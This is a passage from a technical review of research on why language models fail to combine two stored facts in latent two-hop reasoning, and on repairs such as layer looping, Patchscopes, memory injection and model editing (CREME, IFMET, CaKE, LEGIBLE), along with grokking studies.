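In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) call choosing among many layer sequences in hindsight a "multiple-comparisons trap". On a multiple-choice version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, about two-thirds of the sequences that had succeeded in their search failed after the researchers reordered the answer options. A sequence that had really helped the model solve the puzzle should still have worked.

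### Layers fixed in advance

Repairs become much smaller when researchers use the same layers for every question. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran blocks of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Every combination of first and last layer lowered accuracy from the usual 68.75 per cent. Scoring each question by its best pair of layers would have hidden this, because that method counts the answers a block corrects and ignores those it makes wrong.

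Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, also found that plain repetition usually hurts. They argue that the layers above a block have learned to work with its output after one pass, so a second full pass gives them an unfamiliar state. Their remedy is to take smaller steps:

x ← (1 − 1/K) x + (1/K) g(x)

Here x is the hidden state, g(x) is the block's output, and K is the number of steps. With K = 2, each step moves the state halfway to the block's output. The full method then mixes the result with the output of one ordinary pass.

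The largest gain was 2.64 percentage points, for Qwen3 4B on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but that comparison reports only the best configuration for each family of models. In a stricter test, Chen and colleagues fixed the layers for Qwen3 30B before scoring any benchmark. Accuracy rose by 0.19 to 1.14 points on all eight benchmarks that measured it. Even these gains don't show that the model completed another lookup, because the smaller steps are designed to end near where one ordinary pass would.

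Lys and colleagues used a similar remedy, averaging the repeated states with the original one, and added a control with random noise of matched magnitude. They chose the layers using WinoGrande and kept them for the other tests. On school mathematics problems, Gemma 2 2B scored 25.0 per cent normally, 26.0 with averaged repetition and 24.8 with noise. The noise didn't help, but the difference between repetition and noise is about the size of each score's standard error (1.2 points). The control also used only one noisy run per question, so it doesn't show what hundreds of runs would produce.

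Larger models seem to gain little from running layers twice. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) used separate text to choose a block of layers in Qwen3 8B, then ran it twice, which increased layer passes from 36 to 45. Accuracy rose from 89.4 to 91.4 per cent on school mathematics and from 76.0 to 76.6 per cent on harder problems, but neither change was statistically significant. In *CircuitProbe*, Panuganti (2026) reports gains of 0.4 to 10 points in four models of up to 3 billion parameters, but losses of 1.6 and 5.6 points in two models with about 7 billion.

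Choosing layers for each task, without seeing the answer, has worked better in at least one case. Štefánik and colleagues used the two or three solved examples that come with each ARC-AGI puzzle to select a sequence of layers, which they applied to the unsolved one. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved from 27.1 to 42.9 per cent on 177 new puzzles. That gain is net of losses, as the model did better on 34 puzzles and worse on six. The same procedure slightly lowered Qwen3 8B's score, from 73.3 to 69.9 per cent. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, sequences chosen from examples scored higher than the normal run in two models and lower in five.

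The layer sequences that helped mostly made a single extra pass through a short block of early or middle layers. To see why others failed, Štefánik and colleagues compared 419 pairs of sequences on mathematics problems. Both sequences in a pair had the same amount of layer repetition, but only one gave the right answer. In 69 per cent of the pairs, the unsuccessful sequence's final state pointed further away from the states the model normally produces.

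A failed back-patch doesn't prove that the lower layers lack the fact, especially when the patch spans many layers. If a researcher copies a state from layer 30 into layer 4, layer 5 receives something very different from its usual input. Layer 5 may hold the right fact about Lennon and still fail to retrieve it.

### Routing the first answer into the second question

Back-patching returns a state to its own position. The Chain-of-Thought Patchscope, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced before Biran and colleagues' experiment, sends it to a different position, where the next lookup needs it. One of their questions asks for "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The bridge entity is Microsoft, and the answer is Satya Nadella. The method works as follows:

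1. Process "the company that created Visual Basic Script" separately, and record the state at its last token after one layer.
2. Process "The current CEO of" separately, and replace the state at "of" with the recorded one at a chosen layer.
3. Continue the run, and count the answer as correct if "Satya Nadella" appears within 20 generated tokens.

The second part now continues as if the prompt had named Microsoft. In the original question, the model processes "The current CEO of" before it identifies the company, and separating the parts removes that context. Some of the benefit might therefore come from the simpler first question.

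Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested Vicuna 13B on 46 questions whose separate facts it knew. With a hidden state moved to an earlier layer, the model answered 50 per cent correctly, compared with 19.57 per cent normally and 35.71 per cent when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The first two figures correspond to 23 and nine correct answers out of 46. The third would be 16.4 answers, which is impossible, but it matches 15 out of 42, so the researchers may have scored the step-by-step answers on fewer questions.

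The comparison also favours the Patchscope. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so the method could use 1,600 combinations of source and target layers, and a question counted as solved if any one of them worked. Each of the other methods had a single attempt, and written reasoning had to reach the answer within 20 tokens, barely enough for one sentence. The Patchscope also needs someone to mark where the first part of the question ends, which was easy here because the researchers had built the questions from known parts.

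The choice of questions makes accidental successes more likely. In 33 of the 46, the first hop goes from a food to its country, and the second goes from the country to its capital, currency, language or largest city. A short description of Japan could easily mention Tokyo even if the model hadn't used the request for a capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and don't claim that it outperforms written reasoning in general.

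The most useful finding by Ghandeharioun and colleagues may be that hidden states from most source layers could produce the right answer when patched into a target between layers 6 and 16, while patches into later layers usually failed. They suggest that by those later layers the model has already processed the second relation and can no longer apply it to the new entity. Shi likewise found that inserting a country's hidden state worked in fairly early layers but not in late ones.

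## Can inserting the missing entity or editing weights repair the answer?

Back-patching reuses what the model has already computed, so it may not help if the model never identifies John Lennon. Researchers have therefore tried supplying the missing entity, either by adding it to the model's internal values during a run or by changing the weights. These repairs often make the right answer more probable, but not always enough for the model to output it. Most also require someone to know the bridge entity in advance.

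### Adding an entity during the run

Sakarvadia and colleagues call their method memory injection. The "memory" is the name that the prompt leaves out. One of their prompts is "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", and the memory is "The Great Barrier Reef". The method has three steps:

1. Split the memory into tokens and make a list B with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry is 1 if the token occurs in the memory and 0 otherwise.
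2. Turn the list into a vector the size of a hidden state by multiplying it by the transpose of the output matrix W.
3. Multiply this vector by a chosen strength, τ, and add it to the output of one attention layer.

In symbols, with a for the attention layer's output:

B* = B Wᵀ
a ← a + τB*

The second step adds up the output matrix's directions for the tokens in the name, so the injected vector pushes the model towards outputting "Great", "Barrier" and "Reef". This is meant to make later layers process the prompt as being about the reef and retrieve its location.

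In the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, injecting "Great Barrier Reef" at layer 9 with a strength of 4 nearly tripled the probability of "Australia", a 189 per cent increase. The model may have looked up the reef's location, but the name is so closely associated with Australia that injecting it might favour "Australia" whatever the question. Injecting it into a question about which animals build the reef would help show which explanation is right.

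The table gives Sakarvadia and colleagues' results for two sets of prompts. They wrote 106 prompts by hand and generated 1,000 from a database. One of the generated prompts is "The country of citizenship of the director of Lilli's Marriage is".

| Model | Prompts | Average starting probability of the answer | Best average gain | Average gain with random common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Handwritten | 8.7% | 45% | −7.6% to −6.0% |
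| GPT-2 Large | Handwritten | 15.7% | 68% | −9.8% to −4.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | Generated | 0.086% | 424% | −17.1% to 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | Generated | 0.2% | 204% | 3.5% to 17.6% |

The averages leave out results more than two standard deviations from the mean. For each row, the researchers tried 15 strengths at every layer and reported the best combination. Each combination applies to the whole set of prompts, so these figures are less likely to be inflated by chance than the best-pair scores for back-patching.

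The random words show that the content of the injection matters, but they are a weak control. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024) reports that the injected names in the generated set average about five tokens, so they usually add a larger vector than a single common word does. The name of a different film director would be a fairer comparison.

### Why a large gain may leave the answer unchanged

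The 424 per cent gain comes from the prompts with the lowest starting probabilities. An answer that starts at the average of 0.00086 and gains 424 per cent reaches a probability of only 0.0045, so some other word almost certainly ranks higher.

The percentage gains can be misleading. For "The God of Thunder is the son of", injecting "Thor" raised the probability of "Odin" from 0.84 to 3.37 per cent, a gain of about 300 per cent. For a prompt about what the first assassinated president abolished, injecting "Abraham Lincoln" raised "slavery" from 30.46 to 63.09 per cent. That gain is only 107 per cent, but "slavery" must now be the top answer because its probability is above 50 per cent. Sakarvadia and colleagues measured success by the change in probability and didn't report how often the top answer changed.

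Most of the generated prompts may not show failures of composition. GPT-2 Small gave the right answer an average probability of 0.0007 when the prompt named the bridge entity, slightly lower than when it didn't. The model may not have known the facts. The wording may also have contributed, since the expected completion of "The country of citizenship of Jaap Speyer is" was "Dutch", which isn't a country. The handwritten prompts are a better test because naming the entity raised the answer's average probability from 8.7 to 15.7 per cent in the same model.

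How the name is encoded also matters. In later experiments on seven models, including GPT-J, Sakarvadia compared the original encoding, which used the output matrix, with one that ran the name through the model's own layers up to the point of injection. The best gains averaged 182 per cent with the output matrix and 882 per cent with the model's layers. The second method takes about 230,000 times as much arithmetic, though no more than an ordinary run of the model on a few words. These gains are also relative, but they suggest that a model makes better use of an entity in the form the model itself produces when processing the name.

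### Finding a place to edit

An injection lasts for only one run. Li and colleagues instead changed the model's weights, using a method called CREME (Correcting Compositional Reasoning via Model Editing). They first used activation patching to find the modules whose outputs, when copied from a run on the second-hop question, most help the model answer the two-hop question. For the Imagine question, they would run the model on "The spouse of John Lennon is" and save each module's output. They would then copy these outputs, one at a time, into a run on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and measure how much the probability of "Yoko Ono" rises.

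The tests covered the last position and the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. In LLaMA 2 7B, replacing attention outputs at the last position around layers 18 and 19 had the largest effect. These layers fall within the range where the erasure test had also lowered the probability of the right answer. The published results come from replacing outputs in a window of six neighbouring layers, so the location is approximate.

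A successful replacement doesn't prove that the module supplies the bridge entity. In the second-hop run, attention at the last position may already be extracting "Yoko Ono", as in Geva and colleagues' account of single-fact recall. Copying the attention output would then insert part of the answer.

### Writing one association into a matrix

The last step of an attention module multiplies the information it has gathered by a matrix, M, which is separate from the model's final output matrix. Li and colleagues treat M as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k* is the input to M at the last position of the two-hop run. The value v* is the output of M at the last position of the second-hop run. After the edit, the two-hop question should produce v*, the value from the easier second-hop question.

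Many matrices would do this, so the method chooses the one that disturbs other inputs least:

minimise ‖M′K − V‖² subject to M′k* = v*

Here M′ is the edited matrix. K contains keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and V contains the values that the original matrix gives for them. The constraint forces the new association to hold exactly, while the first part keeps the outputs for ordinary text as close as possible to what they were. The solution is a formula that needs no training:

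M′ = M + (v* − Mk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*), where C = KKᵀ

The first bracket is the difference between the value the researchers want and the one the matrix now gives. The rest of the formula determines what share of this difference is added to each input's output. The share is exactly 1 for k*. It might be 0.1 for an input that only slightly resembles k*, so that input's output would move by a tenth of the difference. C⁻¹ gives less weight to features common in ordinary text, since many inputs have them.

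In the main experiments, Li and colleagues applied this edit to six consecutive layers. They averaged the keys and values over runs with random text before the question, so the edit would depend less on one exact context.

### How many answers did CREME correct?

The main measure is how often the right answer becomes more probable than the model's original wrong answer. The table shows the results for LLaMA 2 7B.

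| Method | Original question | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 59.5% | 35.7% |
| Chain-of-Thought Patchscope | 53.0% | not applicable |
| Memory injection | 63.0% | 40.3% |
| CREME | 87.5% | 52.9% |

The right answer was already ahead in 59.5 per cent of the supposed failures. A change of wording explains much of this. Li and colleagues found the failures by asking full questions after eight solved examples, but they scored the repairs on incomplete sentences such as "The nationality of the author of Misery is", and a model can fail one form but pass the other. The starting figure is lower for the paraphrases, probably because many of them are full questions. Li and colleagues also generated the original answers with random sampling, so a recorded wrong answer wasn't always the model's most likely answer.

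The measure is also lenient, because it compares the right answer with only one wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is "England" and the model originally answered "Italy". If it now gives "England" a probability of 5 per cent, "Italy" 3 per cent and "Germany" 40 per cent, the case counts as a success, even though the model would answer "Germany".

Actual accuracy was much lower. CREME raised it from 6.3 to 18.3 per cent on paraphrases, and from 29.9 to 38.3 per cent on related questions, which share the first hop but ask for something else about the bridge entity.

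The related questions help test whether an edit does more than insert an answer. In one example, the model was asked for the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. It answered "France", although the creator was Edgar Allan Poe. After the edit, it answered the United States, and its answer to where Dupin's creator died changed from "Paris" to "Baltimore, Maryland". An edit that inserted only "United States" would not obviously have produced Baltimore. But the average gain on related questions is modest, so most edits don't improve related answers this much.

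Li and colleagues also measured changes in probability, including whether a repair made the original question's answer more probable on unrelated questions, where it would be wrong.

| Probability measured in LLaMA 2 7B | Average before repair | Average gain with memory injection | Average gain with CREME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer to the original question | 3.2% | 221% | 1,700% |
| Right answer to paraphrases | 2.3% | 30% | 799% |
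| Right answer to related questions | 13.1% | 32% | 127% |
| Original answer on unrelated questions | 0.3% | 2,672% | 86% |

Memory injection raised the probability of the original answer far more on unrelated questions than on the one it was meant to repair. This supports the suspicion that the probability of "Australia" might rise regardless of the prompt. The percentage gains again exaggerate changes that start near zero. In OpenAlpaca 3B, CREME's average gain on the original question was 4,330 per cent, from an average starting probability of 7.2 per cent. Li and colleagues point out that these two averages can't be multiplied, since the result would be a probability above 300 per cent.

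Injection may work better than this comparison suggests. Li and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength, but they encoded names with the output matrix, which had worked worst in Sakarvadia's later tests. In OpenAlpaca, they chose layer 26 of 26, which leaves the model almost no computation for a second lookup.

### Carrying an edited fact into the second hop

Researchers who edit facts in models have met the same problem. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The model then answers "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship. Such tests largely exclude memorised shortcuts, because no training text links Picasso to Hartford.

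Many editing methods change MLPs in early layers, where a model looks up facts about an entity named in the prompt. After edits with one such method, PMET, GPT-J correctly answered 64.29 per cent of two-hop questions when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 2.93 per cent when it was the second. Before any edit, it had correctly answered 50.62 per cent of the first group and 41.72 per cent of the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model looks up the second fact at the last position in deeper MLPs, which still hold the old fact. Their erasure tests pointed to layers 17 to 21 of GPT-J's 28.

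Their method, IFMET, therefore edits each fact twice. The first edit uses "The capital city of Spain is" and changes the early MLPs. The second uses a two-hop prompt, "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", and changes the deeper ones. The researchers tested what happens without each part:

| Version | Multi-hop accuracy | Accuracy on the edited fact itself |
|---|---|---|
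| PMET, one ordinary edit | 15.94% | 88.21% |
| IFMET, both edits | 28.38% | 99.56% |
| Without the first edit | 23.14% | 66.59% |
| Second edit uses a one-hop prompt | 17.69% | 100.00% |
| Second edit changes early layers | 15.07% | 99.56% |

Most of the gain disappears unless the second edit uses both a two-hop prompt and deeper layers. This is good evidence that the same fact has to be available in more than one place. Zhang and colleagues built the two-hop prompts from facts in MQuAKE, the benchmark they used for testing, so some prompts may resemble the test questions more than prompts from another source would.

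Changing only the depth of an edit isn't enough. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ROME, the editing method whose formula CREME adapts, at different depths. Edits in later layers generalised poorly, and edited models tended to give the new fact as the answer whatever the context. The paper's Redundant Editing method raised two-hop accuracy by at least 15.5 percentage points over a single edit, nearly doubling it, but made the model's language less natural and affected more unrelated facts.

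### Training on exercises that use the new fact

*CaKE* also argues that a fact must work at more than one depth, but it uses training examples instead of a formula. It starts by distinguishing two kinds of composition failure in Llama 3 8B. In the first, the model could use the second fact when a different description led to the same bridge entity. In the second, the model never managed to use that fact in a two-hop question. Patchscopes found the bridge at the last position in 59.8 per cent of failures of the first kind, but in only 17.7 per cent of the second. Back-patching tended to work better for the first kind. For the second, copying a hidden state from the end of the bridge's description to the last position usually helped more.

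For each new fact, the method creates plain statements and two kinds of exercise. Suppose the new fact is that a certain person is a citizen of Japan:

- One exercise dresses three people in different colours and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. The model must identify the person before it can use the new fact.
- Another states that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks for the page with this person's country. The model must use the new fact first and then find the page.

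A second language model writes the exercises. The edited model then trains on them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them, here in every layer. On one version of MQuAKE, Llama 3 8B answered 57.3 per cent of multi-hop questions correctly after this training, compared with 27.6 per cent after LoRA on the facts alone and 23.2 per cent with the paper's own implementation of IFMET. With ROME, it answered only 17.6 per cent of multi-hop questions correctly, although it could answer 86.8 per cent of the individual hops.

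Shi found that the gain comes from only one kind of question. In a sample of 300 two-hop MQuAKE cases, the newly written entity was the final answer in 241. A model can often answer these correctly just because training has made it likely to output that name. Shi therefore selected 213 questions in which the new entity is the bridge, such as one asking for the head of state of the person's new country.

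| Model | Its own facts, before any edit | Fine-tuning on the fact | CaKE | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 27% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 34% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 30% | 31% | 63% |

On these questions, CaKE's exercises did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrases of the fact. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, neither method moved the hidden state at the bridge position closer to the new country than it was before the edit. The models learned to output "Japan" when asked directly, but the second hop still used a representation closer to the old country.

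### Writing the entity in the form the model reads

Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, trains the hidden state itself. It takes a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, and pulls the state at the end of the phrase towards the one the unedited model has for "Japan" in "This is about Japan". The extra training penalty is:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the state at the end of the phrase and e is the state for "Japan" at the same layer. A second penalty keeps the states for three other people close to their original values. The method applies both penalties at the layer by which the second hop has finished using the bridge (layer 24 in Qwen2.5). Training uses no multi-hop questions.

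The scores in the last column are higher than the models' scores on their own facts, although the second hops differ because the edits changed the bridge entities. The scoring was generous because it accepted a right answer to either of two wordings of the question. Under a stricter rule that rejected any reply naming the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 45 to 53 per cent, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the models' own facts.

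Shi replaced the target e with the direction in the output matrix that makes the model output the entity's name, and kept everything else the same. Accuracy fell to 22–23 per cent, below ordinary fine-tuning. Sakarvadia and colleagues used this kind of direction for memory injection. Together with the large gain from running the name through the model's own layers, this drop suggests that memory injection supplied the right entity in a form that the second hop can hardly use.

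### Damage to other facts

CaKE looks almost harmless on general benchmarks. After CaKE training, Llama 3 8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 63.83 to 62.98 per cent, and its score on school mathematics rose slightly. ROME did more damage to Qwen2.5 7B, lowering its mathematics score from 82.26 to 72.21 per cent.

Shi tested facts closer to the edited one and found much more harm. After an edit to one person's citizenship, for example, Shi checked the model's answers about other people's citizenship that had been correct before the edit. With CaKE, the three models kept only 25 to 39 per cent of such facts. With LEGIBLE, they kept 46 to 66 per cent. AlphaEdit, which edits early MLPs under a constraint that protects other knowledge, kept 93 to 99 per cent, but it answered only 6 to 12 per cent of two-hop questions correctly when only the second hop used an edited fact.

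CREME's published side-effect test would have missed much of this kind of harm. It checks whether the original answer spreads to unrelated questions, but not whether the model starts giving some other wrong answer to a question it used to get right.

### What the repairer has to know

Someone who injects "The Great Barrier Reef" must already know that the question refers to this reef. That person could instead write the name in the prompt, which would turn the question into a one-hop question. Sakarvadia and colleagues hope to select memories automatically, perhaps from a database of facts. But a system that can find Lennon's name in a database could also put it in the prompt, or look up his spouse in the database.

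CREME can be applied without knowing the right answer, but it requires the right second-hop question, such as "The spouse of John Lennon is". That question already contains the bridge entity, and the model answers it correctly without an edit. The edit is therefore useful only if it also corrects questions that nobody has worked out in advance, and the best measure of that is the gain of 8.4 percentage points on related questions. IFMET and CaKE both require the new fact. IFMET also requires another fact that leads to it, and CaKE requires a second model to write exercises.

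LEGIBLE needs only the first fact, which makes it more useful when the later questions are unknown. Shi tested this on facts that Qwen2.5 7B already had, rewriting the first hop in the new form without adding information. The model then answered questions whose second hop used relations that had never appeared in training. Accuracy on questions with both hops known rose from 75 to 89 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57 per cent. The rewrite corrected about three-quarters of the 50 questions the model had originally failed. These results come from rewriting one fact at a time, and accuracy rose only to 81 per cent when Shi wrote all 213 facts into the model together.

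## Why does learning two facts not teach a model to combine them?

The repairs described so far change models after training, but they don't explain why ordinary training leaves a model unable to combine two facts it has learned. To study this, researchers train models on invented facts, which lets them know every example a model has seen. Their experiments suggest that a model stores a fact only where its training examples required it.

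### Composition long after memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers from scratch on a random network of facts. The network had 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 relations, for a total of 40,000 facts. A two-hop question was three tokens long, an entity followed by two relations, as in "Imagine, performer, spouse".

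The training set included each of the 40,000 facts on its own. It also included two-hop questions that used 95 per cent of the facts (practised facts), but none that used the other 5 per cent (isolated facts). The test questions paired facts in ways the model had never seen.

The eight-layer model answered over 99 per cent of its training examples correctly after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new pairings of practised facts had never exceeded 9.2 per cent, so it had mostly memorised the examples. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and accuracy on these pairings became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps, a kind of late generalisation called grokking. Accuracy on new pairings of isolated facts did not improve even after 2 million steps.

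Adding more two-hop questions per practised fact made grokking faster, but adding more entities didn't. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7 per cent on new pairings before it had finished fitting its training data. Wang and colleagues explain this by how much each solution has to store. With 7.2 questions per practised fact, a model that memorises everything must store 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. A model that looks up one fact after another needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours the solution that stores less, and a stronger penalty made grokking faster.

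### Why a fact needs a second copy

After grokking, the model worked in two stages that met at layer 5. The lower layers used the source entity and the first relation to find the bridge entity, which appeared at the position of the first relation. The upper layers combined the bridge entity with the second relation to find the answer.

The logit lens could already decode the bridge entity at layer 5 before grokking began, but the model hardly used it for a long time. Changing the hidden state there had very little effect on the answer at first, and the effect grew as grokking proceeded.

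The two-stage process explains why models fail to combine facts they learned separately. When a question names Lennon, the lower layers can look up his spouse. In a two-hop question, Lennon emerges only at layer 5, so the same fact must also be stored in the upper layers, and only training on two-hop questions leads the model to store a copy there.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested this explanation by varying the two hops separately. It used the same kind of network and an eight-layer model, trained for 3.5 million steps.

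| First hop | Second hop | Accuracy on new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% |

The model could use a new fact as the first hop, but only a practised one as the second. It could use Lennon's marriage to answer a question about "Imagine" if training had included a question about the spouse of the performer of "Jealous Guy", another of his songs. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, describe a similar order of learning, in which models first memorise facts, then combine practised facts in new pairs, and then pair practised facts with new ones.

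Isolated facts work as first hops because the model learns to represent an entity the same way wherever it appears. The researchers took the layer 5 state for a bridge entity from one fact and inserted it into a two-hop question that reached the same entity through a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later, the model began to answer correctly with states from practised facts, at about the time it learned to combine those facts. It then began to do so with states from isolated facts, and its accuracy also rose on questions that used those facts as the first hop.

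The upper layers work differently on single-fact and two-hop questions. For single facts, the logit lens and the attention tests indicate that the lower layers do the lookup. A linear formula could predict the final state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5, so the upper layers mostly convert a finished answer into output. The formula did much worse on two-hop questions. Blocking attention to the subject in layers 6 to 8 had little effect on single facts, but blocking attention to the bridge position in the same layers reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

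### Training the upper layers directly

If the upper layers lack the isolated facts, teaching them those facts should help. The researchers therefore gave layers 6 to 8 extra training, using layer 5 hidden states for the entity and the relation in place of words. For an isolated fact about Lennon's spouse, the input would be the hidden states for "Lennon" and "spouse", and the target would be "Yoko Ono". Accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question the model had failed, although it had still seen no two-hop questions using isolated facts. This is stronger evidence than the readings of hidden states, because the model failed less often once the upper layers were taught the facts they were thought to lack.

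The form of the input matters too. In another version, the upper half of the model learned from embeddings, the vectors that represent words as they enter the network. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when only the second hop was isolated, but to only about 4 per cent when both hops were. When only the first hop was isolated, accuracy fell from over 80 to about 6 per cent, so the extra training had damaged an ability the model already had. Training the two halves separately raised accuracy to 25 per cent when only the first hop was isolated and to 15 per cent when both were.

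The paper's recommended fix is a looped transformer, which uses the same layers for both hops. Wang and colleagues had also found that sharing parameters between layers let a model combine facts it had learned only in isolation, though The Decoder's *transformer models grok their way to implicit reasoning* notes that this took longer than with facts it had practised combining.

### Invented facts in pretrained models

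Models trained from scratch on three-token questions are very different from GPT-4o. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, first circulated as *The Two-Hop Curse*, tests whether a model already trained on ordinary text can combine new facts. It uses 693 chains of invented facts. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on every individual fact, using 30 wordings of each question. For 450 of the chains, they also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps. They kept the other 243 chains for testing.

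All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored at chance. The two open models assigned the correct answers about the same probability as answers shuffled between questions, so they showed no sign of even a faint preference for the right city.

Wang and colleagues' results predict this, because both facts in each test question were isolated. Training also included only 0.5 two-hop questions per fact in the 450 demonstrated chains, far below the 7.2 per fact that led to slow grokking.

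Storing the facts in the wrong order can't be the whole problem. If the model scattered facts at random across its layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second in about half of the chains, and accuracy should be around 50 per cent. The researchers still tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts. They then trained all layers on two-hop questions. The model's error on the test answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

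The training examples for layers 12 to 24 still named the person, as in "In which city was Hay born?" Those layers therefore learned to respond to the hidden states that the lower layers produce from the written name. A state that is about to produce "Hay" as an answer may be quite different. The paper suggests that this kind of mismatch causes the failure. Shi later succeeded in rewriting bridge entities in the form that the second hop reads, which supports this explanation.

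The researchers also tried to make the model find the bridge entity by adding a second term to the training error:

total error = error in predicting text + c × error in representing the bridge entity

Here c is the weight on the second term, which applied to the state after layer 10, at the end of the words that describe the bridge entity. The model learned to represent the bridge entity in the training chains but not in the test chains, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have used the right bridge entity if it had found it.

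Results were much better when only the first fact was invented. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts like this, the model recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. It correctly answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions without writing out its steps. Assuming it rarely guessed right without knowing the real fact, it combined about 31 per cent of the pairs it knew (20/65).

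Memorised answers can't explain these successes, so the successes are good evidence of latent reasoning. The paper doesn't establish why one real fact makes such a difference. A plausible explanation is that pretraining had already given the model practice in using the real fact as a second hop. The edits Zhang and colleagues made to GPT-J fit this pattern, since the model used a changed fact far more often as the first hop than as the second. But those edits changed only early layers, so some asymmetry was to be expected.

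Fine-tuning on both invented facts in the same document also raised accuracy above chance. This is weaker evidence of composition, because a model can learn to associate Russ and Showing directly when they appear together. Accuracy fell back to chance when facts from ten other chains separated the two invented facts.

### Can a model learn that an answer is also a subject?

A list of invented facts contains nothing to indicate that "Lennon" as an answer and "Lennon" as the subject of a question are the same person. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) supplied this link by adding training examples called identity bridges. The input and answer in each example are both the bridge entity, such as "Lennon" followed by "Lennon".

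Before adding identity bridges to the training data, the researchers took the hidden state in which a small GPT-2 model was about to answer with a bridge entity and inserted it where the next question would name that entity. The model completely failed to find the final answer. After training on single facts and identity bridges, but no two-hop questions, the tested transformers reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the simplest two-hop task. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the bridges, accuracy closely followed the share left intact.

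In March 2026, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, proved a result of this kind for a simplified transformer. Applied to the Imagine example, the training data would be:

(Imagine, performer) → John Lennon
(John Lennon, spouse) → Yoko Ono
(John Lennon, identity) → John Lennon

The test is:

(Imagine, spouse) → Yoko Ono

With the third kind of example, the identity bridge, the model makes no errors on the test. Without it, the error rate is 1 − 1/N for N possible chains, the same as guessing. The proof is based on the vectors that the model's attention layer computes for each entity. The inputs "Imagine" and "John Lennon" must both produce the output "John Lennon", so training makes their vectors point in almost the same direction. What the model learns about Lennon's spouse then carries over to the song. In experiments with GPT-2, average accuracy was 99.7 per cent with identity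 bridges and 0 per cent without them.

But the test question leaves out "performer", as does "The spouse of Imagine is", one of the prompts Biran and colleagues used to detect shortcuts. The theorem therefore explains how a model can associate the source directly with the answer, but doesn't show that the model performs one lookup after another. The association is harmless only because each source entity in the proof has a single first relation. If the data included both Mozart's mother and his father, the vector for "Mozart" would have to resemble both parents, and the question "Mozart, birthplace" wouldn't indicate which parent was meant.

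Xu and colleagues make other simplifying assumptions. Every prompt has two tokens, the word vectors start out unrelated to one another, and they train the attention part before a linear layer above it. They say only that identity bridges are necessary in this simplified setting, not that language models in general need them.

Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler model, which gives each token its own score for every possible answer and adds the scores up:

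score(answer) = W(source, answer) + W(first relation, answer) + W(second relation, answer)

No term in this model depends on both the source and the first relation, so the model can't look up the bridge entity. It still answers correctly because training favours solutions in which tokens share structure, and the source takes on the bridge entity's association with the answer.

Such a shortcut should become less accurate as the number of first relations grows. When Lin and colleagues increased that number from one to nine, accuracy did fall in the simple model, standard GPT-2, and transformers built in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma. Accuracy fell less when GPT-2 started with smaller weights or was trained with stronger weight decay. Under these conditions, the states for a source and its first relation also moved closer to those for the bridge entity itself, which looks more like a real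 first hop.

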